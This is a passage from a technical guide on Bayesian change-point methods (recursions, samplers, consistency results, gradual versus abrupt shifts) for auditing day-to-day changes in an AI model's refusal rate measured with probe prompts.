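On day $t$ the regime can have $t$ different ages, so a 60-day series takes 1,830 updates and a full year takes 66,795. The number of updates grows with the square of the series length, which is manageable for daily counts. For much longer series, Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely ages once their total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) keeps only a fixed number of ages.

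With 200 probes a day, each day's update multiplies the weights by about 0.07 on average, so after roughly nine months they are too small to store as double-precision numbers. The auditor can avoid this by rescaling the weights to add up to 1 every day and storing the logarithm of their total before rescaling. The sum of these logarithms is the log-probability of the whole series.

Changing how the recursion starts can also correct the prior's bias towards a change right after the first day of monitoring. Adams and MacKay describe two starting conditions. The first regime can begin with the first observation, as above, or it can already be under way, with its age drawn from a distribution proportional to the probability that a regime lasts that long. The second option fails when $\beta$ is 1 or less, because these probabilities then add up to infinity.

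An auditor who knows the model's release date can count the age from then. If the model was released 90 days before monitoring began, the hazard after the first day of monitoring is 0.2% instead of 17%. The prior for a single change then favours day 1 over day 30 by only about 1.2 to one, instead of 47 to one.

The recursion also works with other models, as long as the auditor can calculate each segment's marginal likelihood. This calculation may have to be numerical, as with beta-binomial noise. Under the common-probability prior, the hazard is $p$, and the auditor averages the results over the possible values of $p$.

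### Averaging over beta

The auditor rarely knows the right value of $\beta$. Ko and colleagues and Mastrantonio both draw a new value at every step of their samplers. *Simulation-based Bayesian analysis for multiple changepoints* warns against doing this with an exact recursion, because every new value means repeating a calculation whose running time is quadratic in the length of the series. The auditor can avoid this problem by using a grid of a few dozen values. The segment likelihoods do not depend on $\beta$, so the auditor can calculate them once and reuse them for the whole grid.

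For each value $\beta_i$, the recursion gives the probability of the counts, and Bayes' rule turns this into a weight:

$$P(\beta_i\mid y)\propto P(\beta_i)\,P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid\beta_i)$$

The final probability of a change on any date is the weighted average of the probabilities under the individual values. This is the calculation for the four-day series with a coarse grid:

| $\beta$ | Prior weight | Probability of the counts | Posterior weight | Chance of a change after day 2 |
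|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.0000114 | 16% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.0000324 | 57% | 87% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.0000749 | 27% | 94% |

The weighted average is 87%. About 30 values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 3 should be enough. Each value's prior weight should be the prior probability of the interval around it. Using the prior density at the point would give too much weight to small values, because they lie closer together.

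### Why shared levels break the recursion

The recursion assumes that the rates in different regimes are independent. *Efficient Bayesian analysis of multiple changepoint models with dependence across segments* says the direct methods require this independence. A shared-level model violates it by design, because it is meant to detect when an earlier rate returns.

On day 41 of the rollback example, just after the second change, the probability of the new count depends on whether the rate returns to its first level. The estimate of that level depends on which earlier days belong to it, but the recursion does not retain this assignment. It stores only the age of the current regime and has already summed over every way of dividing the days before that regime. Tracking every possibility separately is infeasible, because there are about $10^{60}$ ways to sort 60 days into groups with a common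 rate.

If an auditor assumes at most three changes, a computer can go through all 166,027 possible divisions of the series. Without such a limit, the usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler starts with one division, proposes a small alteration, accepts or rejects it by a rule that involves the posterior, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the rule is correct and the moves can reach every division, then in the long run the sampler spends time on each division in proportion to its posterior probability.

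Some authors simplify the computation by not allowing earlier rates to return. Murph, Storlie and colleagues (2023), in *Bayes Watch*, monitor the input data of a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which patients need palliative care. They say they rule out recurring regimes to keep the sampler simple, and they leave such regimes to future work.

### The sampler's moves

The simplest move updates the regime of one day at a time. In Mastrantonio's version, a day at the edge of a regime can stay in it, join the neighbouring regime or become a new regime of its own, while a day in the middle keeps its regime. These moves are good at shifting a change point by a day or two, but on their own they explore the posterior poorly. In Mastrantonio's experiments, they left redundant regimes with similar parameters, and the number of regimes rarely changed.

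A split move cuts a regime in two, and a merge move joins two neighbouring regimes. Martínez and Mena propose a split with probability $q$ and otherwise a merge. To split, the sampler picks one of the $n_g$ regimes that are longer than a day, and then one of the $n_s-1$ places where that regime of $n_s$ days can be cut. If there are $k$ regimes before the split, the sampler accepts it with probability

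$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{P(\text{new division}\mid y)}{P(\text{old division}\mid y)}\cdot\frac{n_g\,(n_s-1)}{k}\right\}$$

The last factor corrects for the difference between the number of possible cuts and the number of possible merges. The sampler can cut any of $n_g$ regimes, and the chosen one at any of $n_s-1$ places, but afterwards there are only $k$ neighbouring pairs to merge. Without the correction, the sampler would visit some divisions too often because more moves lead to them. A third move, the shuffle, redraws the boundary between two neighbouring regimes, so a change point can jump many days at once.

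When there is only one regime, the sampler always proposes a split, and the factors before and after the posterior ratio become $1-q$ and $T-1$. In the running example with $\beta=0.2$, a single change after day 30 is about 210,000 times as probable under the posterior as no change. With $q=1/2$, the sampler would always accept this split when proposed, and would undo it only about once in six million attempts.

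Mastrantonio uses the one-day move in half the iterations and the split and merge moves in a quarter each. Each run has 130,000 iterations. Mastrantonio discards the first 80,000 as burn-in, the period in which the starting point still influences the results, and keeps every tenth iteration after that, which leaves 5,000 draws.

A shared-level sampler also has to decide which regimes have the same rate. For refusal counts, it can reassign one regime at a time. An existing level has weight equal to the number of other regimes at that level times the probability of this regime's counts given those regimes' counts. A new level has weight $\beta$ times the regime's own marginal likelihood. In the rollback example with $\beta=1$, the third regime would have an almost 99% probability of returning to the first level.

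Ahrabian and colleagues combine such a step with moves that add, remove or shift a change point. When their sampler adds a change point, it gives both halves new levels, which a later step can match with existing ones. Their published acceptance ratio omits the prior probability of the level labels, which a standard ratio would include. The sampler may therefore not target exactly the model's posterior, so it is important to test an implementation against exact results.

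### The dispute over the 2015 sampler

A more serious problem is that Ko and colleagues' sampler can remove regimes but never create them. It reconsiders an observation only if the observations on either side belong to different regimes, and the observation must then join one of those two regimes. In the paper's own example, eleven observations have the regime labels 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The ninth observation is alone in regime 4, so it must join regime 3 or regime 5, which eliminates regime 4. The first and last observations can keep a regime of their own if they already have one, but they cannot start one.

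The paper presents this as a useful way to prune unnecessary regimes and recommends starting with many regimes of equal length. It also states that any starting number is legitimate in theory. That cannot be right, because a run that starts with one regime will never have more.

Mastrantonio points out that a sufficiently long run ends with one regime whatever the data, so the sampler does not draw from the posterior. If the number of regimes falls below the true number early on, it can never rise back to it. Even if the sampler reaches the true number, there is always some chance that two regimes will merge, and no later step can separate them.

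Mastrantonio also finds mistakes in the formulas. The joint probability of the regimes contains an extra factor, as if another regime began right after the end of the series. Some of the sampling probabilities depend on information they shouldn't. These mistakes matter much less. For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, if a day lies between two regimes and the later one has 20 other days, the correct odds of the day joining the earlier regime differ from the published odds by about 5%. If the later regime is the last in the series, the odds are the same.

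The published results could hardly be further apart. The table shows the number of regimes each side found with this sampler.

| Data | Ko and colleagues, 1,000 runs each | Mastrantonio's reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| 150 simulated values, two regimes | Two in 99.7% | – |
| 150 simulated values, three regimes | Three in 93.5%, two in 6.5% | – |
| 1,500 simulated values, seven regimes | – | One in all 200 series |
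| British coal-mining disasters | Two in 77.23% | One |
| US economic growth | Two in nearly 100% | – |
| Indoor radon | – | One |

The first two rows are for a known variance. When Ko and colleagues also estimated the variance, 99.5% and 91.1% of the results were correct. Their figure of 77.23% for the mining data needs some correction, since 77.23% of 1,000 runs is not a whole number. The mining data are the only series on which both sides report results, and those results directly contradict each other.

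The length of the runs may be part of the explanation. Ko and colleagues recorded the number of regimes after 5,000 sweeps through the data, while Mastrantonio ran 130,000 iterations. When only one change is left, the sampler loses it if the boundary drifts to one end of the series, leaving a regime of a single day, and that day then joins the neighbouring regime.

This happens sooner when the evidence is weaker. In the running example with only 14 days on each side of the change and $\beta=0.2$, the posterior among divisions with one change puts the boundary right after day 1 about once in 900 draws. A run of 5,000 sweeps could easily lose the change, and a run of 130,000 almost certainly would. With 30 days on each side, the boundary falls there only about once in 35 million draws, so even the longer run would probably keep the change.

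By this reasoning, run length alone cannot explain Mastrantonio's results. In all 200 simulated series, the mean jumps from 0 to 5 after the fiftieth value, and giving the first two regimes separate parameters improves the log-likelihood by about 150 nats. For the mining data, using two rates improves it by about 35 nats. Chance drift would not remove such changes in 130,000 iterations.

The starting point is a more likely cause. If the runs began with one regime, they could only end with one. Poor initial parameters could have the same effect, because a regime that happens to fit better than the next can take over all of the next regime's days, one after another, in a single sweep. Mastrantonio's paper does not report how these runs started, but the code for the simulations and the mining data is public, so others can check.

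The starting point also helps to explain Ko and colleagues' success. A run that begins with many regimes loses the weakly supported ones first and then stays for a long time at the changes with strong evidence, so it can end at the right number of regimes without being a valid sampler. But the final numbers from 1,000 separate runs measure how reliably the pruning stops in the same place, not the posterior probability of each number. An auditor could not use them to report, say, a 20% chance of a second change.

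A search in December 2026 found no published reply from Ko, Chong or Ghosh. The criticism does not seem to be widely known, since the literature review in *Bayes Watch* describes their model as a way to avoid fixing the number of states without mentioning the problem. The model itself is sound, and with fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the exact recursion can replace the faulty sampler.

### Checks before trusting a sampler

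A sampler that is stuck at one regime looks stable, so a single long run is weak evidence that it has converged. The auditor should start at least four runs from different points, such as one regime for the whole series, a separate regime for every day, and two random divisions. All the runs should produce the same probabilities for the number of regimes and for a change on each date. This check would have revealed the flaw in the 2015 sampler.

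Counting the accepted moves also helps. After the burn-in, a run should create about as many regimes as it removes. If it only removes them, something is wrong, and if it rarely does either, it needs better proposals or more time. Martínez and Mena used two standard diagnostics for their exchange-rate data. Gelman and Rubin's diagnostic compares the variation between runs with the variation within them, and Raftery and Lewis's estimates how many iterations a given precision requires.

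Simulated data can reveal errors that all the runs share. For each of several hundred simulated series, the auditor draws a division and a set of rates from the prior, generates counts from them with the same number of probes per day as the real series, and runs the sampler. If the sampler is correct, the posterior probability of no change, averaged over all the series, must equal its prior probability. For Mastrantonio's model with $\beta=0.2$ and 60 days, this prior probability is 41%. With 400 simulated series, the average should be within about five percentage points of that value. A sampler that always collapses to one regime would give 100%.

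The strictest test compares the sampler with the exact recursion. If the auditor forces every regime in a shared-level sampler to take a new rate, the results should match the recursion's under the same prior on the change points. With 5,000 independent draws, the standard error of each daily probability would be at most 0.7 percentage points. Successive draws resemble each other, so the real error will be larger, but a discrepancy of several points on many dates indicates a bug.

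This comparison does not test the step that matches regimes with earlier levels. The auditor can test that step on a very short series. Ten days can be sorted into groups that each have a single rate in 115,975 ways, few enough for a computer to calculate the posterior probability of each one. Martínez and Mena's results for 15 observations are also exact, because a series of that length can be divided into consecutive regimes in only 16,384 ways.

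## Checking how well abrupt shifts are recovered

The abrupt version of the running example has one known change, after day 30, so an auditor can use it to check how soon the left-to-right model detects the shift. With flat priors on the rates and every count at its average, the evidence for this change grows at first by about 0.9 nats a day.

The prior, by contrast, counts against a change. With $\beta=0.2$, a regime that has lasted 30 days ends on the next day with probability $0.2/30.2$, or 0.66%, which is a penalty of 5.0 nats. The new regime must then last through its first days, when the hazard is high, which raises the total penalty to between 5.4 and 5.6 nats. *Pi-Change* (2026) makes the general point that a prior on the number and location of change points acts as a penalty on the log-likelihood.

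| Day of analysis | Days at the new rate | Evidence for a change after day 30 (nats) | Prior cost (nats) | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 15% |
| 37 | 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 52% |
| 40 | 10 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 93% |
| 60 | 30 | 17.9 | 5.6 | over 99.99% |

The last column gives the probability of a change on any date, assuming there is at most one. This is higher than the probability for day 30 alone because neighbouring dates, such as days 29 and 31, also have some probability. The total passes 50% on day 37 and 95% on day 41. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 makes a change less likely under the prior, which adds about one nat to the penalty for a change and delays these dates by roughly a day.

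Binomial noise in real counts gives the evidence on day 40 a standard deviation of about 5 nats, so one auditor may have only 2 or 3 nats by then and another 12. The evidence for a change after day 30 exceeds its prior penalty in about two thirds of series by day 40 and in about 94% by day 50.

Estimating the size of the shift precisely takes longer than detecting it. On day 40, if the date of the shift is treated as known, the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points. By day 60 it has narrowed to between 2.1 and 3.9 points. The estimate of the date is also fairly precise by then, with a 97% probability that the last day at the old rate fell within days 28 to 32.

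### Simulations with seven regimes

One change in 60 days is an easy case for a model that does not fix the number of regimes in advance. Mastrantonio tested the left-to-right model on longer series, simulating 100 under each of two schemes, each with 1,500 normally distributed values and seven regimes. For comparison, Mastrantonio fitted Chib's model with every number of regimes from four to ten and chose among the fits by BIC, which subtracts a penalty for each extra parameter from the log-likelihood.

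| Scheme | Model | Found seven regimes | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Mastrantonio | 96 of 100 | Eight in 3, nine in 1 |
| Easier | Chib with BIC | 99 of 100 | Eight in 1 |
| Harder | Mastrantonio | 75 of 100 | Five in 17, eight in 6, six in 1, nine in 1 |
| Harder | Chib with BIC | 23 of 100 | Five in 66 |

In the easier scheme, the mean changes at every change point, often by several standard deviations. Chib's model did slightly better than Mastrantonio's here, but it had the advantage of a short list of candidates that included the right answer. Mastrantonio's model succeeded in 96 series even though its prior favoured many hundreds of regimes.

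The harder scheme contains a regime of only 50 values between two longer regimes with the same distribution. The short regime differs from them only in its variance, which is 0.1 instead of 1. When either model finds five regimes instead of seven, it has usually merged the short regime with its two neighbours. An auditor could see the same pattern after a faulty update and a quick rollback.

Mastrantonio also scored the divisions with the Rand index, the share of pairs of values that the estimated division correctly places in the same regime or in different regimes. In the harder scheme, the median score was 0.995 for Mastrantonio's model and 0.725 for Chib's. In the easier scheme, the lowest score for any series was 0.986 for Mastrantonio's model and 0.969 for Chib's. An estimate can therefore have the wrong number of regimes and still divide the series almost perfectly, if the extra regime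 is only a few values long.

The 96% success rate is weak evidence about refusals, because the changes in the easier scheme are so large. Merging any two neighbouring regimes in that scheme would lower the log-likelihood by at least about 120 nats, compared with 22.4 nats for the whole 60 days of the running example. The harder scheme is a better guide. Fitting its short regime separately raises the log-likelihood by about 34 nats, which must offset the penalty for two change points, and the model missed that regime in roughly one series in six. The comparison is still rough, because Mastrantonio's prior gave the regime means a variance of 1,000, which heavily penalises every additional regime.

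### From normal data to counts of rare events

The yearly counts of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962 are the closest published case to a changing refusal rate. Mastrantonio modelled them with the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial for rare events such as these. The most probable number of regimes was two. The rate fell from about 3.0 disasters a year (95% interval 2.5 to 3.6) to 0.92 (0.71 to 1.17), and the last year at the old rate was most probably 1890 (interval 1886 to 1896). Chib's model gave nearly the same rates and the same interval for the date.

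The posterior for the number of regimes remained wide, and the 95% interval for $\beta$ ran from 0.05 to 1.02. In a 60-day series, those endpoints correspond to prior expectations of about one regime and about 15. So the analysis dates a large fall to within about five years and estimates both rates well, but does not establish whether there were further, smaller changes. The rate in the mining series also fell by a factor of more than three, a larger change than the 1.6-fold rise in the running example, although the mining series has only about 190 events and the running example has 780 refusals.

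Normal simulations also represent refusals poorly because the mean and variance of a normal regime can change separately, while in the binomial model the rate fixes both. The variance-only change in the harder scheme therefore has no binomial counterpart. Its nearest equivalent is live traffic in which the refusal rate varies more around the same average, which only a beta-binomial model could detect.

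Rare counts are also skewed. At a refusal rate of 0.5%, an auditor with 200 probes a day expects one refusal a day. Five or more occur by chance on about one day in 280, so about one 60-day series in five contains such a day. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would make it a one-in-4,400 event, and a change-point model built on that distribution would tend to open a new regime for it. The binomial likelihood avoids this mistake, but a day of probes still provides little evidence of a shift when refusals are rare. A day at 0.8% provides only about 0.15 nats of evidence against a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of what a day at 8% provides against 5%.

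*Change-point analysis for binomial autoregressive model with application to price stability counts* (2024) tests change-point detection on counts with an upper limit, like refusals out of 200, but uses a non-Bayesian method that picks the division that gives the shortest description of the data. In its simulations, changes in the success probability were easier to find than changes in the correlation between neighbouring counts, even when the smallest change was 0.04 in the probability and 0.25 in the correlation. This is mildly encouraging because an auditor of refusals wants to track the probability.

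Even with these results, an auditor still needs to run a simulation with their own numbers. The exact recursion is fast enough to run on a thousand simulated series, each with the real number of probes, the measured base rate and a known shift. The auditor can then count how often the model finds the shift and measure how far off the estimated date is. If the probes come from a fixed list, the simulation should give each prompt its own refusal probability instead of drawing binomial counts.

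### Why the number of groups may never settle

In ordinary Dirichlet-process mixtures, which ignore the order of the observations, the posterior does not settle on the true number of regimes, even with large amounts of data.

In *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) consider data that all come from one normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their model is a mixture of normals with variance 1 and an unknown number of means. With a concentration parameter of 1, they show that the probability of a single group cannot exceed about 74% in the limit, and then prove that it falls to zero.

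The reason is easiest to see with daily refusal counts. Under the restaurant rule, a grouping that leaves one particular day on its own has prior probability $\beta/(n-1)$ relative to a single group of all $n$ days. There are $n$ days to choose from, so the combined prior odds of a one-day group are

$$n\cdot\frac{\beta}{n-1}\approx\beta$$

More data do not reduce this figure, because each new day is another candidate for the extra group. An average count of 10 refusals is about 26 times as probable at a rate of 5% as under a flat prior, so giving such a day its own rate divides the odds by about 26, however long the series is. The odds of a superfluous one-day group therefore stay near $\beta/26$. Groups of two or more days add further terms, and Miller and Harrison prove that the sum of these terms grows without limit in the normal example.

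With $\beta=0.2$, $\beta/26$ is less than 1%, so a failure in the limit can be trivial in practice. But the failure is very general. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) extend the result to essentially all discrete distributions, including the binomial and the Poisson, and to many continuous ones. They regard it as a misuse of the model rather than a defect, since Dirichlet-process mixtures were designed to estimate the overall distribution of the data and do that well. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, a review of the known results. The distribution of the data and the weights and values of the components can be recovered, but the number of components cannot, unless a step after the analysis merges or removes the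 small surplus groups.

The surplus groups stay small. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) proves that when the data come from $K$ components, the share of observations outside the first $K$ components of the stick-breaking construction shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The number of groups still grows with the logarithm of $n$ if the concentration parameter is fixed and large enough. The proof covers smooth continuous distributions that differ only in location, so it does not apply directly to refusal counts.

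In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) found that the overestimate of the number of groups was limited in samples of ordinary size, and that a suitable summary of the posterior could often correct it. Assuming the wrong distribution for the data was a bigger problem and sometimes produced far too many groups. An auditor would make an equivalent mistake by using a binomial likelihood for noisy live traffic, or by assuming constant rates for a series that climbs steadily.

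### What a prior on the concentration parameter changes

These failures concern a fixed concentration parameter. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that putting a prior on this parameter can restore consistency, meaning that the probability of the true number of groups goes to 1. If a long series contains only a few groups, a large concentration parameter becomes implausible, so the parameter's posterior shrinks towards zero at a rate of about $1/\log n$. The prior odds of one more group shrink with it.

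The theorem assumes that the components have bounded ranges, as uniform and truncated normal distributions do, and that these ranges do not overlap. It also assumes that the model has exactly the right distribution for the data. Ascolani and colleagues expect that even a slight error would make the number of groups grow without limit. Refusal counts cannot meet the condition on overlap, because any count from 0 to 200 is possible at refusal rates of both 5% and 8%. Mastrantonio's half-normal prior on $\beta$ does satisfy the theorem's conditions on the prior.

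### When regimes must be contiguous

The proofs of inconsistency for mixtures rely on moving single observations out of a group. A change-point model does not allow this for most days. Removing day 17 from a regime spanning days 1 to 30 would leave two separate pieces with the same rate, which a left-to-right model rules out. Only a day at the edge of a regime can become its own regime with one extra change point. The number of such days depends on the number of regimes, not on the length of the series, so the theorems for mixtures do not apply to change-point models.

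A short calculation shows that a left-to-right model with a fixed $\beta$ is inconsistent all the same. Suppose the true rate never changes. The posterior odds of a single change after day 1 against no change in $T$ days are

$$\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{T-1+\beta}{T-1}\cdot\frac{m(y_1)\,m(y_2,\dots,y_T)}{m(y_1,\dots,y_T)}$$

where $m$ is the marginal likelihood of a segment. As $T$ grows, the middle factor goes to 1, and the last one approaches the ratio between the probability of the first day's count under the prior and its probability at the true rate. Neither the prior odds nor the evidence goes to zero. With $\beta=0.2$ and 10 refusals on day 1, the product is about one sixth of 1/26, or 0.6%. Short first regimes of all lengths together come to about 1.4% with average counts. The probability of the correct answer, a single regime, therefore stops short of 100% no matter how many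 years of data the auditor collects. The same thing happens after each real change, because the hazard jumps back up to one in six.

This failure is much milder than the one Miller and Harrison found. Counting the first regime's age from the model's release date reduces it further, but doesn't reduce it for regimes that begin during monitoring.

A prior on $\beta$ should help here too, though slowly. With a flat prior and no shifts, the posterior mean of $\beta$ falls from about 0.24 after 60 days to 0.17 after a year and 0.12 after ten years. Even if adding the prior makes the change-point model consistent, an auditor would hardly notice the benefit during an AI model's deployment.

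Other priors on contiguous regimes do have consistency theorems. Lian (2008), in *Posterior Convergence and Model Estimation in Bayesian Change-point Problems*, proved that the posterior concentrates on the true number of constant segments if the noise is normal with known variance and the prior limits the number of segments. Lian's prior also spreads the change points over the whole series, so the probability of a change within the first day shrinks as the series gets longer. The left-to-right prior keeps that probability at 17%, which is why the calculation above gives a different result.

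Guha and Datta (2021), in *On Posterior consistency of Bayesian Changepoint models*, give each observation the same small probability of starting a new segment, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the series length $n$ grows. They prove, again with normal noise, that the Bayes factor of a wrong number of change points against the true model goes to zero. This result is weaker than Lian's because it compares the true model with one wrong model at a time, and the number of wrong models grows with the series.

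| Model | Does the posterior settle on the true number? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, fixed $\beta$ | No | Proved, including for binomial counts |
| Mixture, prior on $\beta$ | Yes, for well-separated components | Proved for bounded distributions, not for binomial counts |
| Left-to-right, fixed $\beta$ | No | Follows from the calculation above |
| Left-to-right, prior on $\beta$ | Perhaps, very slowly | Not proved by any of these papers |
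| Contiguous segments, evenly spread change points | Yes | Proved for normal noise, not for binomial counts |

A shared-level model needs separate treatment because its Dirichlet process groups regimes instead of days. The theorems for mixtures describe what happens as the number of grouped items goes to infinity, but two months of monitoring may contain only three or four regimes.

*Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021), a review, notes that even the positive theorems guarantee reliable recovery of change points only when neighbouring levels differ by a minimum amount. Lian shows that recovery becomes difficult when jumps are about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and jumps of this size can go undetected even in a long series. Lian also proves that, in some of these borderline cases, a method that always settles on the right number of change points must have larger errors in the estimated levels.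 A preference for few regimes makes the model merge regimes separated by small but real shifts.

### What to report first

The number of regimes is the least stable result of the analysis, so it should not be the main finding reported. In the running example on day 60, with average counts, raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 increases the probability of more than two regimes from about 4% to about 10%, while the probability of a change after one of days 28 to 32 stays close to 97%. Chance runs in real counts would also affect the probability of more than two regimes more than the probability of a change in that window.

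An auditor should therefore first report the probability of at least one change in a stated window. To test whether a particular release altered the model's behaviour, the auditor should choose a window of a few days around the release before looking at the counts. Otherwise, the auditor can give the shortest run of dates that contains the change with at least 95% probability. The probability for any window is the share of posterior draws with at least one change in it. Adding up the daily probabilities gives the expected number of changes, which can exceed 1. Because the probability depends on the prior, the auditor should also report $\beta$ and the Bayes factor.

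The auditor then reports the size of the shift in percentage points, with an interval. The simplest way to keep this estimate from depending on the number of regimes is to compare two fixed periods, such as the week before the window and the week after it. In each posterior draw, the auditor averages the daily rates over each week and subtracts the first average from the second. A draw with an extra one-day regime then gives almost the same answer as a draw without it. On day 60 of the running example, the auditor would report roughly this: the refusal rate almost certainly rose, by about 3 percentage points (2.1 to 3.9). The rise most probably came after day 30, and with 97% probability it came after one of days 28 to 32.

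The auditor can then report the number of regimes as a full distribution, under at least two values of $\beta$. Reporting only the most probable number hides too much, as the coal-mining data show. The probability of a further regime that lasted at least a week is often more useful, because superfluous regimes tend to be very short. Miller and Harrison warn that simply ignoring tiny groups means abandoning the model without a clear alternative. This probability avoids that objection because it can be computed from the posterior, but the auditor should fix the minimum length in advance. A one-week minimum would exclude a faulty update that the provider withdrew after three days.

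## Handling shifts that are gradual

In the gradual version of the running example, the rate climbs in a straight line from 5% to 8%. A model that assumes a constant rate between change points can represent this climb only as a series of steps. With 200 probes a day it detects no steps, and with much more data it detects several, although the rate never jumps.

### Three causes of the same curve

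A slow rise can come from the system, a rollout or the users. In a true drift, the system itself changes a little every day, for example because the provider keeps retraining a safety filter. In a staged rollout, the provider runs two fixed versions side by side and sends a growing share of requests to the new one. In live traffic, a change in what users ask can raise the rate even if the system stays the same. In the earlier medical example, the system refuses 23% of medical requests and 3% of all others, so the overall refusal rate rises from 5% to 8% when the medical share of traffic grows from 10% to 25%.

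The daily totals can look identical in all three cases, so the auditor needs other evidence. Using a fixed list of probes rules out a change in the users. To tell a drift from a rollout, the auditor can repeat individual prompts. Suppose the old version always answers ten of the prompts and the new one always refuses them, and the auditor sends each prompt 20 times on day 30. Halfway through a rollout that assigns requests at random, each of the ten gets about 10 refusals. In a drift, the model is likely to start refusing different prompts at different times, so some would get almost no refusals and others almost 20. The auditor must have been repeating these prompts all along, because nobody knows in advance which ones an update will affect.

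If a provider rolls out a new version account by account instead of request by request, an auditor with one account sees an abrupt change and cannot tell how far the rollout has got. Spreading the probes over several accounts solves this.

### Why the model reports no change

When a rate rises in a straight line and the auditor splits the data at any point, the average rates of the two parts differ by half the total rise, here 1.5 percentage points. A split in the middle improves the fit most, with average rates of 5.75% before it and 7.25% after. If the counts equal their expected values, this split raises the log-likelihood by 5.6 nats, a quarter of the 22.4 nats for the abrupt shift, because the gain grows with the square of the difference in rates.

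Under a flat prior, adding a second unknown rate lowers the log Bayes factor by about 4.5 nats, which leaves a Bayes factor of about 3 for a change after day 30. The left-to-right prior with $\beta=0.2$ then lowers the log odds of that change by another 5.6 nats. If the model allows at most one change, which can fall on any date, the counts reduce the probability of a change from 39% to about 23%. With equal weight on all 59 dates, the Bayes factor is 1.2, compared with 1.6 million for the abrupt version of the shift.

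This also makes the estimate of how much the rate rose too low. The estimate averages the difference between the first and last weeks over posterior draws, which works well for an abrupt shift. Here, more than three quarters of the draws contain no change, so the average rise is about 0.3 percentage points, while the true rise is 2.65. An auditor who relied on this output would report that the model was stable.

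The counts contain evidence of the rise. A straight line fits them 7.4 nats better than a constant rate, which corresponds to a slope almost four standard errors from zero. The step model misses the rise because a step is a poor approximation to a line and the prior on change points is strict.

### The number of regimes depends on the amount of data

With more probes, the model does report changes, but their number has no meaning. Suppose it divides the climb into $k$ equal regimes. Compared with the true line, the fit loses

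$$\text{loss}(k)\approx\frac{N\Delta^2}{24\,\bar r(1-\bar r)\,k^2}$$

nats, where $N$ is the total number of probes, $\Delta$ the total rise and $\bar r$ the average rate. Doubling the number of regimes cuts the loss to a quarter. But each extra regime also has a cost $c$, which is about 10 nats with a flat prior and $\beta=0.2$. Roughly half of this comes from the additional unknown rate and half from the prior on change points. The total, $\text{loss}(k)+ck$, is smallest at

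$$k\approx\left(\frac{N\Delta^2}{12\,\bar r(1-\bar r)\,c}\right)^{1/3}$$

The best number of regimes therefore grows roughly as the cube root of the number of probes. The last column of the table uses a fuller approximation that also sums the probabilities of all possible dates.

| Probes a day | Loss with one regime (nats) | Cube-root formula | Most probable number of regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
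| 200 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 74 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 20,000 | 740 | 5.3 | 6 |

Three auditors who watched the same service over the same 60 days could thus report zero, two and five updates solely because their budgets differed.

Boysen, Kempe and colleagues (2009), in *Consistencies and rates of convergence of jump-penalized least squares estimators*, prove related results for a non-Bayesian method that fits step functions and adds the same penalty for every jump. For a steadily rising curve, they divide the total rise into $k$ equal parts, so the best step function with $k$ levels is off by at most $1/(2k)$ of the rise. They balance this error against the penalty by using about $(n/\log n)^{1/3}$ jumps for $n$ observations. The logarithm appears because their penalty must grow slowly with the number of observations, as the penalty for an extra rate does here.

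The fitted curve provably converges to the true one. On a ramp, the estimated rate for each day therefore becomes more accurate with more data, even though the estimated number of regimes never settles. If the true curve is a step function, the method eventually finds exactly the right number of jumps.

Mixture models have a similar problem. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) prove in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that if the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any given number of groups goes to zero as the data grow. The posterior for one data set may look concentrated on one number, but a larger data set would move it to a higher one. They conjecture that the same holds for Dirichlet-process mixtures. Chaumeny and colleagues think errors of this kind are common in practice and perhaps unavoidable.

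Setting a maximum number of regimes does not help. Cai and colleagues find that the posterior then typically concentrates on that maximum. On the ramp with 20,000 probes a day, a change-point model limited to four regimes would put nearly all of its posterior probability on four.

*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) makes the more basic objection that asking for the true number of groups is meaningless when the groups are only a convenient description. The regimes that a change-point model fits to a gradual shift are groups of this kind.

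### What the estimated dates mean

When a model with one change is fitted to a smooth curve, the estimated date is still meaningful. Song, Banerjee and Kosorok (2014), in *Asymptotics for change-point models under varying degrees of mis-specification*, define the target as the split the method would choose with unlimited data. At this point the curve crosses the midpoint between the two fitted levels, which on the ramp happens at the end of day 30. This date is a fair estimate of when the rate was halfway up, but nothing in particular happened on that day.

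The estimated date is also much less precise. For a true step, the error in the date is inversely proportional to the number of observations, but for a smooth curve it is inversely proportional only to the cube root of that number. A thousand times as much data therefore reduces the error by a factor of a thousand for a step but only ten for a smooth curve.

Song and colleagues mainly study the cases in between, where the curve is smooth but steep. Which theory fits best depends on both the steepness and the sample size. In their simulations with a fixed steep curve, small samples behaved as if the curve were a step, and only large samples showed the slower cube-root behaviour.

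Quick rollouts are therefore harmless for a small audit. Suppose the rate in the running example rises from 5% to 8% over five days around day 30 instead of overnight. A single step then fits only about 0.6 nats worse than the true curve, out of a total of more than 20. With 20,000 probes a day, the step would fit about 60 nats worse, and the model would add regimes to approximate the gradual rise.

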